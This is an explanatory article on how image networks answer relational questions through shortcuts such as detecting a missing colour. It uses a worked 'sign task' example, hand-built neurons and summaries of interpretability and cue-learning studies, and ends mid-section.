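# Neural networks that answer relational questions by noticing what is missing, and how to detect them

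## Relational questions and the simpler rules that can replace them

The answer to a relational question about a picture depends on how two or more objects compare, or on where they sit relative to each other, rather than on which features the picture contains. Examples are "Is the triangle above the disc?", "Are these two shapes the same?" and "Does the largest object lie between the two smaller ones?" Researchers train neural networks (programs that adjust their internal numbers to fit a set of examples) to answer such questions, and usually judge a network by the share of answers it gets right. A network can score well on that measure without comparing anything. If red objects appear in every picture where the triangle is below the disc and never where it is above, a network that answers "yes" to the first question whenever red is missing will do as well as one that checks positions.

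### Relations and features

The distinction between a relation and a feature comes from logic and psychology. In *Structure-Mapping*, a theory of how people understand analogies, Gentner (1983) drew it by counting arguments, the things a description applies to. An attribute, such as LARGE(x), takes one argument. A relation takes two or more, so COLLIDE(x, y) is a relation, as is "between", which takes three. Gentner also addressed the fact that "large" implies a comparison, since a large star and a large mouse are large only for their kind. It still counts as an attribute because the standard of comparison lies outside the scene, whereas "larger than" is a relation when both objects are in the scene.

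The same test applies to questions about pictures. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, gave two examples from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders. Answering "What is the size of the brown sphere?" requires finding one object and reading off a property. Answering whether any rubber thing is the same size as the yellow metallic cylinder requires comparing objects. A question can mention position without being relational. Santoro and colleagues counted "Is the blue object on the top or bottom of the scene?" as non-relational, since answering it requires locating the object relative to the frame of the picture, not to another object.

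Nothing in a picture marks it as a relational problem. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) scattered small square patterns on a blank background and labelled the same images in two ways. One set of labels recorded whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and the second set recorded whether any two patterns were identical. The network could learn which problem to solve only from the labels.

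The small networks of 2018 learned the side-by-side problem almost at once but struggled with sameness. Larger and newer systems do much better, though not uniformly. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models (systems that take both pictures and text) two example pictures that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and a nonsense word for them. The models then had to pick which of two further pictures the word also applied to. One kept the pattern but changed all the objects, and the other reused the original objects but broke the pattern. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini picked the relational match 32% of the time and GPT-5.4 picked it every time. Minegishi and colleagues stress that neither choice is wrong because the examples fit both readings, so the test measures which reading a system defaults to. There is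 now little doubt that a network can represent a relation, but a particular network, trained on a particular set of pictures, may not have learned to use one.

### What a network computes

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is a few numbers that give its colour. A network takes those numbers in and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron here is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products, and adds one further constant, the bias (which has nothing to do with prejudice):

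z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

In many networks, the neuron then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative z with zero. The neuron's output is called its activation. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1, inputs of 3 and 4 give z = 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so its activation is 3. If the second input rises to 8, z is −1 and the activation is 0.

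Neurons in the first layer take pixels as input, and neurons in later layers take the activations of earlier ones. In a convolutional network, a common design for pictures, the early layers apply the same small sets of weights across the whole image, so a pattern such as an edge produces a similar response wherever it lies. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer. For a yes-or-no question there are two scores, and the network gives the answer with the higher one.

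Training sets a network's weights and biases using a training set of labelled pictures. The training procedure runs the network on these pictures, measures how far its scores are from the correct answers, and adjusts every weight and bias slightly to reduce the error. Researchers keep back other pictures, the test set, to measure how well the finished network does on examples it wasn't trained on. They commonly collect all the pictures first and split them at random, so both sets come from the same source, called the training distribution. This is the process that generates the training pictures, including any accidental regularities it has.

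Training checks only whether the network's answer is correct, not how the network reached it. In the running example of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a network must learn to tell landbirds from waterbirds. It receives images and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird.

### Shortcuts

The current technical use of "shortcut" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts the rules a network might learn by how widely each one works. Some rules fail on the training pictures themselves. Others work on the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same source, as happens when a network has memorised its examples (overfitting). A shortcut gives right answers on the training distribution, including new pictures, but differs from the rule the designers intended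 and fails where the two rules give different answers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) still uses nearly the same definition.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the idea with a network that had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules fitted the data: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. A plain three-layer network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the stars and moons were in other places, because it had learned to go by location.

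Nothing in the training setup favoured shape, although a person would go by shape without thinking and would hardly call "top right or bottom left" the easy rule. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version published in The Gradient by members of the same team, points out that location and shape were both valid solutions, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. The design of the network matters as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut.

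The definition depends on which rule is intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is in the eye of the beholder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the dependence explicit. Somebody first has to decide which features are relevant to the task, and a correlation between the answer and any other feature is then spurious, even if it is perfect. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds really do spend more time near water). Others come from how somebody gathered the pictures, as when every waterbird photograph in a collection happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. That correlation is a property of the data, and the signature becomes a shortcut only if the network relies on it.

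Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

A shortcut does no harm as long as the pictures come from the same source, but it can cause errors when the source changes. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

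### The sign task

A small constructed example shows the problem precisely. Its numbers were chosen for illustration and do not come from a trained network.

Every picture contains a white triangle (the sign), a blue disc, and one filler square in a random place. The question is always whether the sign is above the disc. When it is above, the program that draws the pictures makes the filler green, yellow or purple. When the sign is below, the program makes the filler red. There are 10,000 training pictures, half of each kind. At least three rules fit them:

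- The relation rule compares the height of the sign with the height of the disc, and answers yes if the sign is higher.
- The absence rule checks for red, and answers yes if there is none.
- The presence rule checks for green, yellow or purple, and answers yes if one of them is there.

Each rule gets all 10,000 pictures right, but only the relation rule is the intended one. In general, an absence rule is any rule that answers yes because some feature is not found, and a presence rule is any rule that answers yes because one is found. In the sign task, neither of these colour rules uses the sign or the disc, so both would still score 100% if someone erased those objects from every picture.

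*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single neuron can compute an absence rule. The absence rule can be restated as "no if there is red, otherwise yes", which needs only one colour detector and a default answer.

Sorting the training pictures by the relation and by the presence of red gives four cells:

| | No red in the picture | Red in the picture |
|---|---|---|
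| Sign above disc (correct answer: yes) | 5,000 pictures | 0 pictures |
| Sign below disc (correct answer: no) | 0 pictures | 5,000 pictures |

Training fills two of the four cells. All three rules agree in the filled cells, but the relation rule disagrees with both colour rules in the empty ones. When the sign is above the disc and the filler is red, the relation rule gives yes and both colour rules give no. These answers are reversed when the sign is below the disc and the filler is green. A test to distinguish the relation rule from the colour rules would need pictures from the empty cells, known as conflict pictures, but the generator never draws any.

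The table separates the relation rule from the two colour rules, but not the colour rules from each other. Every picture has exactly one filler, in one of four colours, so "no red" and "some green, yellow or purple" are equivalent in all four cells. The two colour rules give different answers only for new kinds of picture. If the filler is orange, or there is no filler, the absence rule gives yes and the presence rule gives no. If a picture has both a red square and a green square, the absence rule gives no and the presence rule gives yes.

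*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes the same layout for robot controllers that receive a spoken or written task along with a camera image. In training, task A always comes with irrelevant visual cue A, and task B with cue B. A controller can therefore ignore the instruction and follow the cue. Only the crossed pairs, task A with cue B and task B with cue A, show whether it follows the instruction or the cue.

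### Why a perfect test score settles nothing

Suppose the designers of the sign task draw a test set of 2,000 new pictures from the same program, as is usual. Every picture falls into a filled cell, so the relation rule, the absence rule and the presence rule all score 100%. A test set of two million pictures would give the same result, because they would come from the same program.

Suppose someone starts with certain odds that the network uses the relation rule rather than the absence rule. Each right answer should multiply those odds by the chance of a right answer under the relation rule, divided by the chance of a right answer under the absence rule. On pictures from this generator both chances are 1, so the odds stay the same however many answers the network gets right. Right answers on these pictures are therefore no evidence of relational reasoning.

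The test set still rules out memorisation, because a network that had only stored the 10,000 training pictures would have nothing stored for the new ones. But a perfect score does not show whether the network uses colour. Adapting a maxim from animal psychology, Geirhos and colleagues propose that we should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance equally well. This principle puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the high-level ability, but we cannot use it to determine which rule a given network has learned.

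Real data are seldom as clean as the sign task, but a few exceptions do little to reveal the absence rule. Suppose the program mistakenly gave a red filler to 1% of the pictures with the sign above. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, half of them with the sign above, the absence rule would get about 50 wrong. Its score would drop to 99.5%, which most people would attribute to ordinary error.

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created a similar shortcut. Its pictures are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. In one version of the data, the generator placed matching red squares only to the left of the circle, so counting every red square gave the right answer. This is in effect a presence rule with counting added. A network trained on that version answered 100% of questions correctly on pictures of the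 same kind. When pictures also had red squares on the wrong side, its accuracy fell to 49%, and to 8% on questions that named targets by both colour and shape and involved two reference objects. It still answered every non-relational question correctly, such as whether there was any red circle, so it could find the objects but was not comparing their positions.

A test score can mislead even when nobody has planted a regularity in the data. Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, trained six kinds of network to judge whether two shapes were the same. Five scored high on held-out pictures from the training source. Puebla and Bowers then tested the networks on the same question using other picture sets with different shapes, such as arrows or straight lines, and none did well on all of them. These failures show that the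 networks had not learned sameness in general, but they don't show which rule the networks used instead.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) later studied the same problem in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*. They trained a six-layer network with meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can quickly learn many related tasks. The network was almost perfect on new pictures of all ten kinds it had trained on, but they pointed out that it might only have memorised shallow properties of those pictures. So they trained it again, leaving out one kind of shape each time, and tested it on the kind it had never seen. Accuracy was around 95% or better for seven of the ten kinds and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. These results on held-out shapes are the evidence that the network had learned something about sameness.

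## How a network computes that something is missing

A neuron adds up weighted inputs, and an object that isn't in the picture adds nothing to the sum. A network can still respond to a missing object if one of its neurons is active by default and switches off when the object appears. In the sign task, a neuron that switches off for red would be active for exactly the training pictures where the sign is above the disc.

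### The definition

Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence. Their definition compares two versions of one picture x. Let C = 1 if the picture contains some concept, such as a red object, and C = 0 if it doesn't. Everything else in the picture stays the same. If f is the activation of a neuron, the neuron encodes the absence of the concept in picture x when

f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0])

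In words, adding the concept to the picture lowers the neuron's activation.

The definition depends on intervention, which means changing one thing while the rest stays fixed. A neuron in the sign task might compute only the height of the sign minus the height of the disc. Its activation is lower on training pictures with red than on those without, because red occurs only when the sign is below the disc. But painting a red square into an empty corner moves neither the sign nor the disc, so the activation does not change. This neuron therefore does not encode the absence of red, even though its activation and the presence of red are perfectly correlated in training. Hesse and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier method by Mu and Andreas, which attaches a logical NOT to a neuron when the regions where it is active do not overlap with a concept. That lack of overlap does not show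 that adding the concept would suppress the neuron.

How red is added to the picture also matters. Recolouring a green filler adds red but also removes green, so either change could explain a fall in activation. Adding red alone requires drawing a red square beside the green one. Changing one concept at a time like this is easy in a drawn picture but not in a photograph, where removing an object means filling the hole with something else, which may introduce new concepts. Hesse and colleagues accept that experiments on natural images can only approximate the intervention in their definition.

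Formally, a "concept" here is any family of input patterns that have the same kind of effect on the neuron. People may name the family afterwards, for example "dog snout", but the definition doesn't require that such a name exist.

### Building the neuron

To prove that networks can encode the absence of a concept, Hesse and colleagues construct a neuron that does so. They start from a layer whose neurons all detect things that are present. The new neuron needs a negative weight from the neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive potential, their term for whatever keeps the new neuron active when the concept is missing.

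The sign task needs a red detector first. Suppose each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue light, and the background is black. A first-layer neuron with weights 1, −2 and −2 and a ReLU gives 1 for a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0). It gives 0 for white, blue, green, yellow, purple and black pixels, because their weighted sums are zero or negative. Taking the largest value over the whole picture gives a single number r, which is 1 if there is red anywhere and 0 if there is none. The next neuron computes

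z = 1 − 2r

The weight from the red detector is −2, and the bias of 1 is the positive potential. Together they make z equal to 1 when red is absent and −1 when it is present. If the network answers yes whenever z is above zero, it follows the absence rule exactly.

A neuron that computes z = b − wr gives the same answers for any b above zero and below w. If b were 0, z would be 0 without red and −w with it. A ReLU would turn both into 0, so the neuron would never be active. If b were 3 and w were 2, z would fall from 3 to 1 when red appears, and the answer would be yes either way.

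Once one layer has done the subtraction, later layers can pass the result on through positive weights. A neuron near the output may therefore encode the absence of red even if none of its own weights are negative, so inspecting only the last layer would not show where the network computed this.

A bias is the simplest positive potential, but Hesse and colleagues describe two others. The neuron can take an average over the previous layer, which stays above zero as long as the picture contains something the layer responds to. It can also use the activation of some other feature. In the sign task, for instance, let s = 1 if the picture contains a white triangle anywhere, and 0 otherwise. Every training picture contains one, so z = s − 2r gives the same values as z = 1 − 2r throughout training. The two neurons give different values when someone erases the sign from a picture without red, since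 z = s − 2r drops from 1 to 0 while z = 1 − 2r stays at 1. An investigator who tried this might conclude that the network uses the sign to answer the question. The network does depend on the sign being present, but not on where the sign is.

A bias has the advantage of being the same for every picture, even an almost empty one. Potential from features can be too low when a picture has few of them. Hesse and colleagues think this is seldom a problem for photographs, which are full of detail, but is more likely with sparse data.

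### When other colours supply the positive potential

In the sign task, positive potential can also come from the green, yellow and purple fillers. Let g = 1 if the picture contains one of these colours and 0 if not, and let the neuron compute z = g − r. Each training picture has exactly one filler, so g = 1 − r and z = 1 − 2r. On the training pictures, this neuron is indistinguishable from the one with a bias, but it mixes the absence rule with the presence rule, because it is fully active only if red is missing and one of the other colours is present.

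There is a whole family of such mixtures:

z = (1 − 2r) + k(g + r − 1)

The second bracket is zero on every training picture, so k can be any number without changing a single training output. With k = 0 the neuron computes the absence rule, with k = 1 it computes g − r, and with k = 2 it computes 2g − 1, which is the presence rule. They differ only on pictures that the generator never draws:

| Fillers in the picture | Absence rule: 1 − 2r | Mixture: g − r | Presence rule: 2g − 1 |
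|---|---|---|---|
| One green | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One red | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One orange, or none | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| One green and one red | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The definition of encoded absence separates these cases correctly. Adding a red square to a picture with a green one lowers 1 − 2r by 2 and g − r by 1, so both neurons encode the absence of red. The presence-rule neuron stays at 1, so it does not encode that absence. Recolouring the green square red instead lowers all three neurons from 1 to −1, so this change does not distinguish the presence rule from the absence rule.

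The Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a 1956 model of insect vision, has the same form as g − r. It subtracts the output of a right-to-left motion detector from that of a left-to-right one. Fruit flies have neurons that are excited by motion in one direction and inhibited by motion in the other. This helps them distinguish ordinary sideways motion from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once. Hesse and colleagues built a small network on this pattern and set its weights by hand. The first layer compares neighbouring pixels in two successive frames. One output then combines the two directions, with a weight of 1 for left-to-right motion and −1 for right-to-left, so only left-to-right motion can raise it. If each direction's detector gives 1 when it finds motion and 0 otherwise, left-to-right motion alone produces 1 and motion in both directions produces 0.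 The network has no biases, so a still scene also produces 0.

### A network that learned to do it

A hand-built network shows that the arrangement is possible, but not that training would find it. Hesse and colleagues therefore trained a network to sort 20,000 generated images of 32 by 32 pixels by whether they contained a green pixel. Every image had between 8 and 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or a mixture of the two, and half of the images also had one green pixel. The number of other pixels followed the same distribution in both classes, so only the green pixel distinguished them.

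The network had only ten weights. It consisted of two layers of 1×1 convolutions, which process each pixel separately. Each layer had no biases and two channels, where a channel is one set of weights applied across the whole image. The first layer used six weights to turn three colour values into two channels, and the second used four to turn those into two outputs. The network then averaged each output over all the pixels.

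In the trained network, one channel of the first layer reacted to green and the other to red and blue. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight from the green channel. This is the construction described above, with other features providing the positive potential, which had to come from the pixels because the network had no biases.

This output averaged 0.22 on images without green, and −0.11 when Hesse and colleagues added a green pixel to the same images. Because the network handles each pixel separately and then averages, these two figures also give the strength of the inhibition. About ten other pixels contributed 0.22 in total, or 0.022 each, while a single green pixel subtracted 0.33, fifteen times as much. The balance therefore depends on how many other pixels there are. With twenty of them and one green pixel, the output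 for "no green pixel" would be about 0.44 − 0.33 = 0.11, which is positive even though the image contains green. A bias would avoid this problem because it does not grow with the number of pixels.

Hesse and colleagues trained the network five times and report the best run, because it did not converge reliably. They attribute this to the network's simplicity. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce an encoded absence, but not how often it does.

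The task was to tell images with a green pixel from images without one, so the absence of green was the intended rule for the second class, not a shortcut. Because there was no relation to compute and no competing rule that the network might have learned instead, the experiment is evidence only for the mechanism by which a network detects that something is missing.

The output for "green pixel" had the opposite signs, with a positive weight from the green channel and a negative weight from the red-and-blue channel. Adding a red pixel therefore lowers this output, so by the definition it encodes the absence of red. But red pixels were equally common in both classes, so they didn't help with this task.

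### Encoding an absence and deciding by it

That by-product shows how little the definition requires. Any fall in activation satisfies it, however small, even if it occurs in only one picture. By this definition, a neuron can encode the absence of red even in a network that answers every question by comparing positions.

Suppose a network for the sign task computes both the relation and the absence rule and adds them up. Let d = 1 if the sign is above the disc and −1 if it is below, and let the network answer yes when the following score is above zero:

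score = p·d + q·(1 − 2r)

Here p and q are positive numbers that set how much each rule counts. Adding red lowers the score by 2q, so the output encodes the absence of red whatever the value of q. On a conflict picture with the sign above the disc and a red filler, the score is p − q. If p is 3 and q is 1, the score is 2 and the network correctly answers yes, but if p is 1 and q is 3, the score is −2 and it answers no. On the training pictures d always equals 1 − 2r, so both networks give 4 for every yes and −4 for every no. Both encode the absence of red, but only the network with the larger q bases its answer on that absence when the two rules conflict.

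Before concluding that a network decides by the absence of red, researchers need to check that adding a red square changes its answer in many pictures while the sign stays above the disc. Finding a neuron whose activation falls is not enough. The square must not cover the sign or the disc, since hiding either could lower the activation for reasons unrelated to colour.

Nearly every neuron encodes the absence of something. If a neuron has a negative weight, some pattern usually raises that input more than the others and so lowers the neuron's total, and any such pattern can count as a concept. This makes it less surprising that Hesse and colleagues found the effect in most of the last-layer neurons they measured in three networks trained on photographs. It is more informative to know which concept lowers a neuron's total, by how much, and whether that changes the network's answer.

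Conversely, a network can follow the absence rule even though neither of its outputs encodes an absence. Suppose the "yes" score is 1 for every picture and the "no" score is 2r. Without red, the scores are 1 and 0, so the network answers yes. With red, they are 1 and 2, so it answers no. Adding red raises the "no" score and leaves the "yes" score unchanged, so neither score falls. The network answers yes by default, and a red detector overrides that answer.

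When the network converts its scores into probabilities with softmax, the usual method, the presence of red lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.27. Softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Hesse and colleagues list a similar arrangement among the alternatives to their main construction. A concept can have positive connections to every neuron in a layer except one, and a step that rescales the layer then lowers that neuron's value.

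### Directions instead of single neurons

In the network with a default answer, neither score encodes the absence of red, but the "yes" score minus the "no" score does, since it equals 1 − 2r. More generally, a network may store a concept in a combination of neurons. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. A direction v is another list of the same length, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. The activation along v is

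a = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

Hesse and colleagues extend their definition by replacing the neuron's activation with this quantity, a. A direction encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers a. For the "yes" and "no" scores, the direction (1, −1)/√2 gives an a of about 0.71 without red and −0.71 with it. A single neuron is the special case in which one entry of v is 1 and the rest are 0.

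Researchers turned to directions because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The study proposes combinations of neurons as better units of analysis. One explanation for why a single neuron responds to unrelated things is superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions. There would then be too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

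Someone who looks for a dedicated red detector can miss an absence rule if the network uses mixed neurons, which respond to more than one feature. Suppose a neuron n in the sign task responds to red and also to white triangles, so that n = r + s. Every picture contains the sign, so n is 1 without red and 2 with it. The next neuron can compute z = 3 − 2n, which again equals 1 − 2r. This network has no dedicated red detector, and n, the neuron with the negative weight, is active in every picture. Hesse and colleagues argue that mixed neurons do not undermine their conclusions, because mixing only adds to the things whose presence or absence a neuron encodes.

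Researchers disagree about how mixed neurons are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the directions extracted by sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for this search. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that in October 2026 the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata went further, estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one large language model have one main function. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative side, counted separately. Cammarata also reinterpreted a well-known neuron in an early image network that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, proposing that it detects V-shaped outlines and that rounded shapes push it the other way. If that is right, the neuron encodes the absence of rounded shapes as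 well as the presence of V-shapes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed.

Directions satisfy the definition even more easily. If adding red changes a layer's activations by a nonzero vector Δ = (Δ₁, Δ₂, …), the activation along the direction opposite to Δ falls by the length of Δ. So if a layer's activations change when a concept is added, some direction in that layer encodes the concept's absence. That direction may have no effect on the answer. If the answer's score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, with weights u₁, u₂ and so on, adding red changes the score by u₁Δ₁ + u₂Δ₂ + …. This sum can be zero even when Δ is large, in which case the layer contains the information that red is missing but the network doesn't use it.

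## Why training settles on the absence rule instead of the relation

Both rules fit every training picture in the sign task, so a network could learn either. Training favours the absence rule because it is simpler to compute and a network can start using it earlier. Once the network is using it, few errors remain to push the network towards another rule.

### What each rule requires

The absence rule needs only the red detector and the default answer already described. It doesn't depend on the red square's position, so the same weights work wherever the square appears.

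The relation rule needs more. Let yᵢ be the height of pixel i, let wᵢ = 1 if that pixel is white, and let bᵢ = 1 if it is blue. If the sign always covers A pixels and the disc always covers B pixels, the network can compute

h = (1/A)·Σ yᵢwᵢ − (1/B)·Σ yᵢbᵢ

The first term is the average height of the sign and the second is the average height of the disc, so h is positive when the sign is higher. This takes two detectors, a different weight for each height, two sums and a subtraction. The network also has to track which height belongs to which object. If it pooled white and blue into a single "object" signal, it could detect objects at heights 8 and 20, but not which of them is the sign.

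This is still a small computation, and an ordinary image network has ample capacity for it, but some very simple networks cannot do it.

### Shuffling the pixels

Take a network made of 1×1 convolutions followed by an average over the whole picture, like the one that Hesse and colleagues trained to find green pixels. It applies the same function φ to each of the N pixels and averages the results:

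f(x) = (1/N)·Σ φ(xᵢ)

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the pixels of a picture in any way leaves f unchanged.

Such a network can compute the absence rule. Suppose a picture has 1,024 pixels and the filler covers 16 of them. Let φ be 1 − 128rᵢ, where rᵢ is 1 for a red pixel and 0 for any other. The average of φ over all pixels is 1 if the picture has no red and 1 − 128 × 16/1,024 = −1 if the filler is red. A threshold at zero then gives the right answer for all 10,000 training pictures.

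But the network cannot compute "above". In any picture with the sign above the disc, we can swap the sign's pixels with background pixels from a free area below the disc. This only rearranges the pixels, so the network's output stays the same, but the correct answer changes from yes to no. The network therefore gets one picture of every pair wrong, and its accuracy on a test made of these pairs is exactly 50%. The generator never draws both pictures of a pair.

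The proof covers only networks that treat each pixel separately, and this limitation makes them useful for checking whether training data contain a shortcut. Most image networks look at patches several pixels wide and combine them over many layers, so they can represent the relation, but whether they learn it depends on how training proceeds.

### How an easy cue crowds out a hard one

A short calculation shows how a network that has access to both rules can end up relying on one. Early in training, a network for the sign task may have a clear red signal but only a faint signal of the relation. Let a be the strength of the relation signal, say 0.1, and let d (1 for above, −1 for below) and r (1 for red) be as before. The score that adds up the two rules is then

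score = p·(a·d) + q·(1 − 2r)

and training adjusts p and q, starting from zero. With the usual measure of error for yes-or-no questions, each small training step raises q in proportion to e and raises p in proportion to a·e, where

e = 1/(1 + exp(a·p + q))

The quantity e is the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong answer. Since p grows a tenth as fast as q, it is always a tenth as large. When q reaches 4, p is 0.4, and the relation contributes only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the score. On a conflict picture with the sign above the disc and a red filler, the score is 0.04 − 4 = −3.96, so the network answers no.

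Meanwhile e has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.017. Training could also strengthen the relation signal by raising a, but that adjustment is proportional to e too, so it slows as the colour rule removes the error. It never stops completely, so the relation signal may grow given enough time, but nothing in the training pictures rewards the network for relying on it instead of colour.

The calculation assumes that the easy signal is stronger from the start, and there is evidence for this. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Before any training, a linear readout could already recover the easy feature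 from the network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy.

The networks eventually output both features with perfect accuracy, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in that layer. Its share kept growing even while the network was learning the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. These networks had to learn the hard feature because they had a separate output for it. The sign task has only one output, and colour is enough to get it right.

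Psychologists have found that animals also learn little from examples they already get right. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) reviews an experiment in which pigeons first memorised the correct response to each photograph in a set, where different responses were assigned to objects of the same kind. The experimenters then removed half of the photographs, so that the remaining photographs of each kind of object shared the same response. The birds already knew the answers, so they made few errors. They later did worse on new objects of the same kinds than birds trained only on the remaining photographs. People showed the same effect, which psychologists call blocking.

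### Experiments on cue choice

To find out which of several cues a network tends to learn, researchers can make the cues equally informative in training and then separate them in testing. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, did this with drawings of simple shapes that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In training, each of the three classes had its own colour, shape, size and range of orientations, so any one of the four cues was enough to give the right answer every time. The test pictures contained all combinations of the cues. A network that relied only on colour would score 100% when the researchers counted colour as the right answer, and 33.3% when they counted any other cue.

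The researchers tried three designs: a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and compares them. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The plain network and the transformer were at chance on everything else, while the convolutional network also learned a little about size, shape and orientation. The ranking changed little over ten random starts. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead.

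The networks could use the cues they neglected. To study what an orientation-based solution looks like, Scimeca and colleagues trained the convolutional network on all the combinations with orientation as the label. The training error stayed low over a wide range of weights around the colour solution, but over a narrower range around the orientation solution. Solutions based on preferred cues also took up far more of the space of possible weights. They attribute this to preferred cues having a shorter minimum description, because earlier theoretical work had found that networks have exponentially more weight settings for simple functions than for complex ones. If so, networks should strongly favour the absence rule over the relation rule. But all four cues were attributes of a single object, so the experiment did not test a relation.

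In an earlier experiment, reported in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons trained on pictures that contained both a pattern and a more abstract symbol. It then scored 95% on patterns alone and 33% on symbols alone. A network trained only on patterns did about as badly on symbols (34%), so the first network had learned almost nothing about the symbols in its training pictures. A third network, trained only on symbols, scored 99.9% on them.

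These studies kept the cues equally reliable throughout training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, asked whether a cue's reliability early in training affects which rule the network learns. Their first experiment used pictures of one of four shapes filled with one of four textures, and the correct answer was the shape. When texture was a very good guide to shape, a small convolutional network was correct on 89.4% of pictures where the two matched but only 5.6% of conflict pictures, compared with 25% for guessing. It gave the answer that went with the texture on 87.9% of the conflict pictures.

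When the first training pictures had random textures instead, the same kind of network scored 0.877 on matched pictures and 0.812 on conflict pictures. Its ordinary test score hardly changed, although it now mostly followed shape. A small transformer was just as prone to the shortcut, scoring 1.000 on matched pictures and 0.038 on conflict pictures. Its conflict score rose to 0.643 when its training began with a mixture of pictures that emphasised outlines and shape.

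Making the pictures harder to see did not help as long as texture still predicted the answer. In a further experiment, Park and colleagues laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and trained simple classifiers on the outputs of networks with fixed weights. For one vision transformer, they trained one classifier on clear pictures whose textures matched the object half the time, and another on degraded pictures whose textures always matched. The two classifiers had nearly the same accuracy when texture and object matched (0.894 and 0.891), but when they conflicted, the first scored 0.725 and the second 0.037.

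The benefit of good early training can disappear quickly. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on the photographs, first with textures that matched the object at various rates and then with pictures in which texture was a strong cue. These are the average scores on conflict pictures for two convolutional networks:

| How often texture matched the object in early training | Before the second stage | After 1 pass through the second-stage pictures | After 48 passes |
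|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| 25% | 0.243 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.154 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 75% | 0.088 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The match rate in the first row was 10%, which is chance level for ten kinds of object, so texture carried no information. Even those networks relied entirely on texture by the end. This suggests that starting the sign task with randomly coloured fillers would help only if later pictures did not restore the old regularity. However, the experiments pit texture against shape, and a relation between two objects may be even harder to learn than a shape.

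### When a network does learn the relation

Networks do sometimes learn a relation without any special design, and the way they are trained affects how easily they learn it. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer that judged whether two lists of numbers were the same. They varied what they call richness, which is how much training changes the hidden layer. In "rich" training the hidden neurons adapt to the task, while in "lazy" training they barely change from their random starting state and the network learns mainly by reweighting their outputs.

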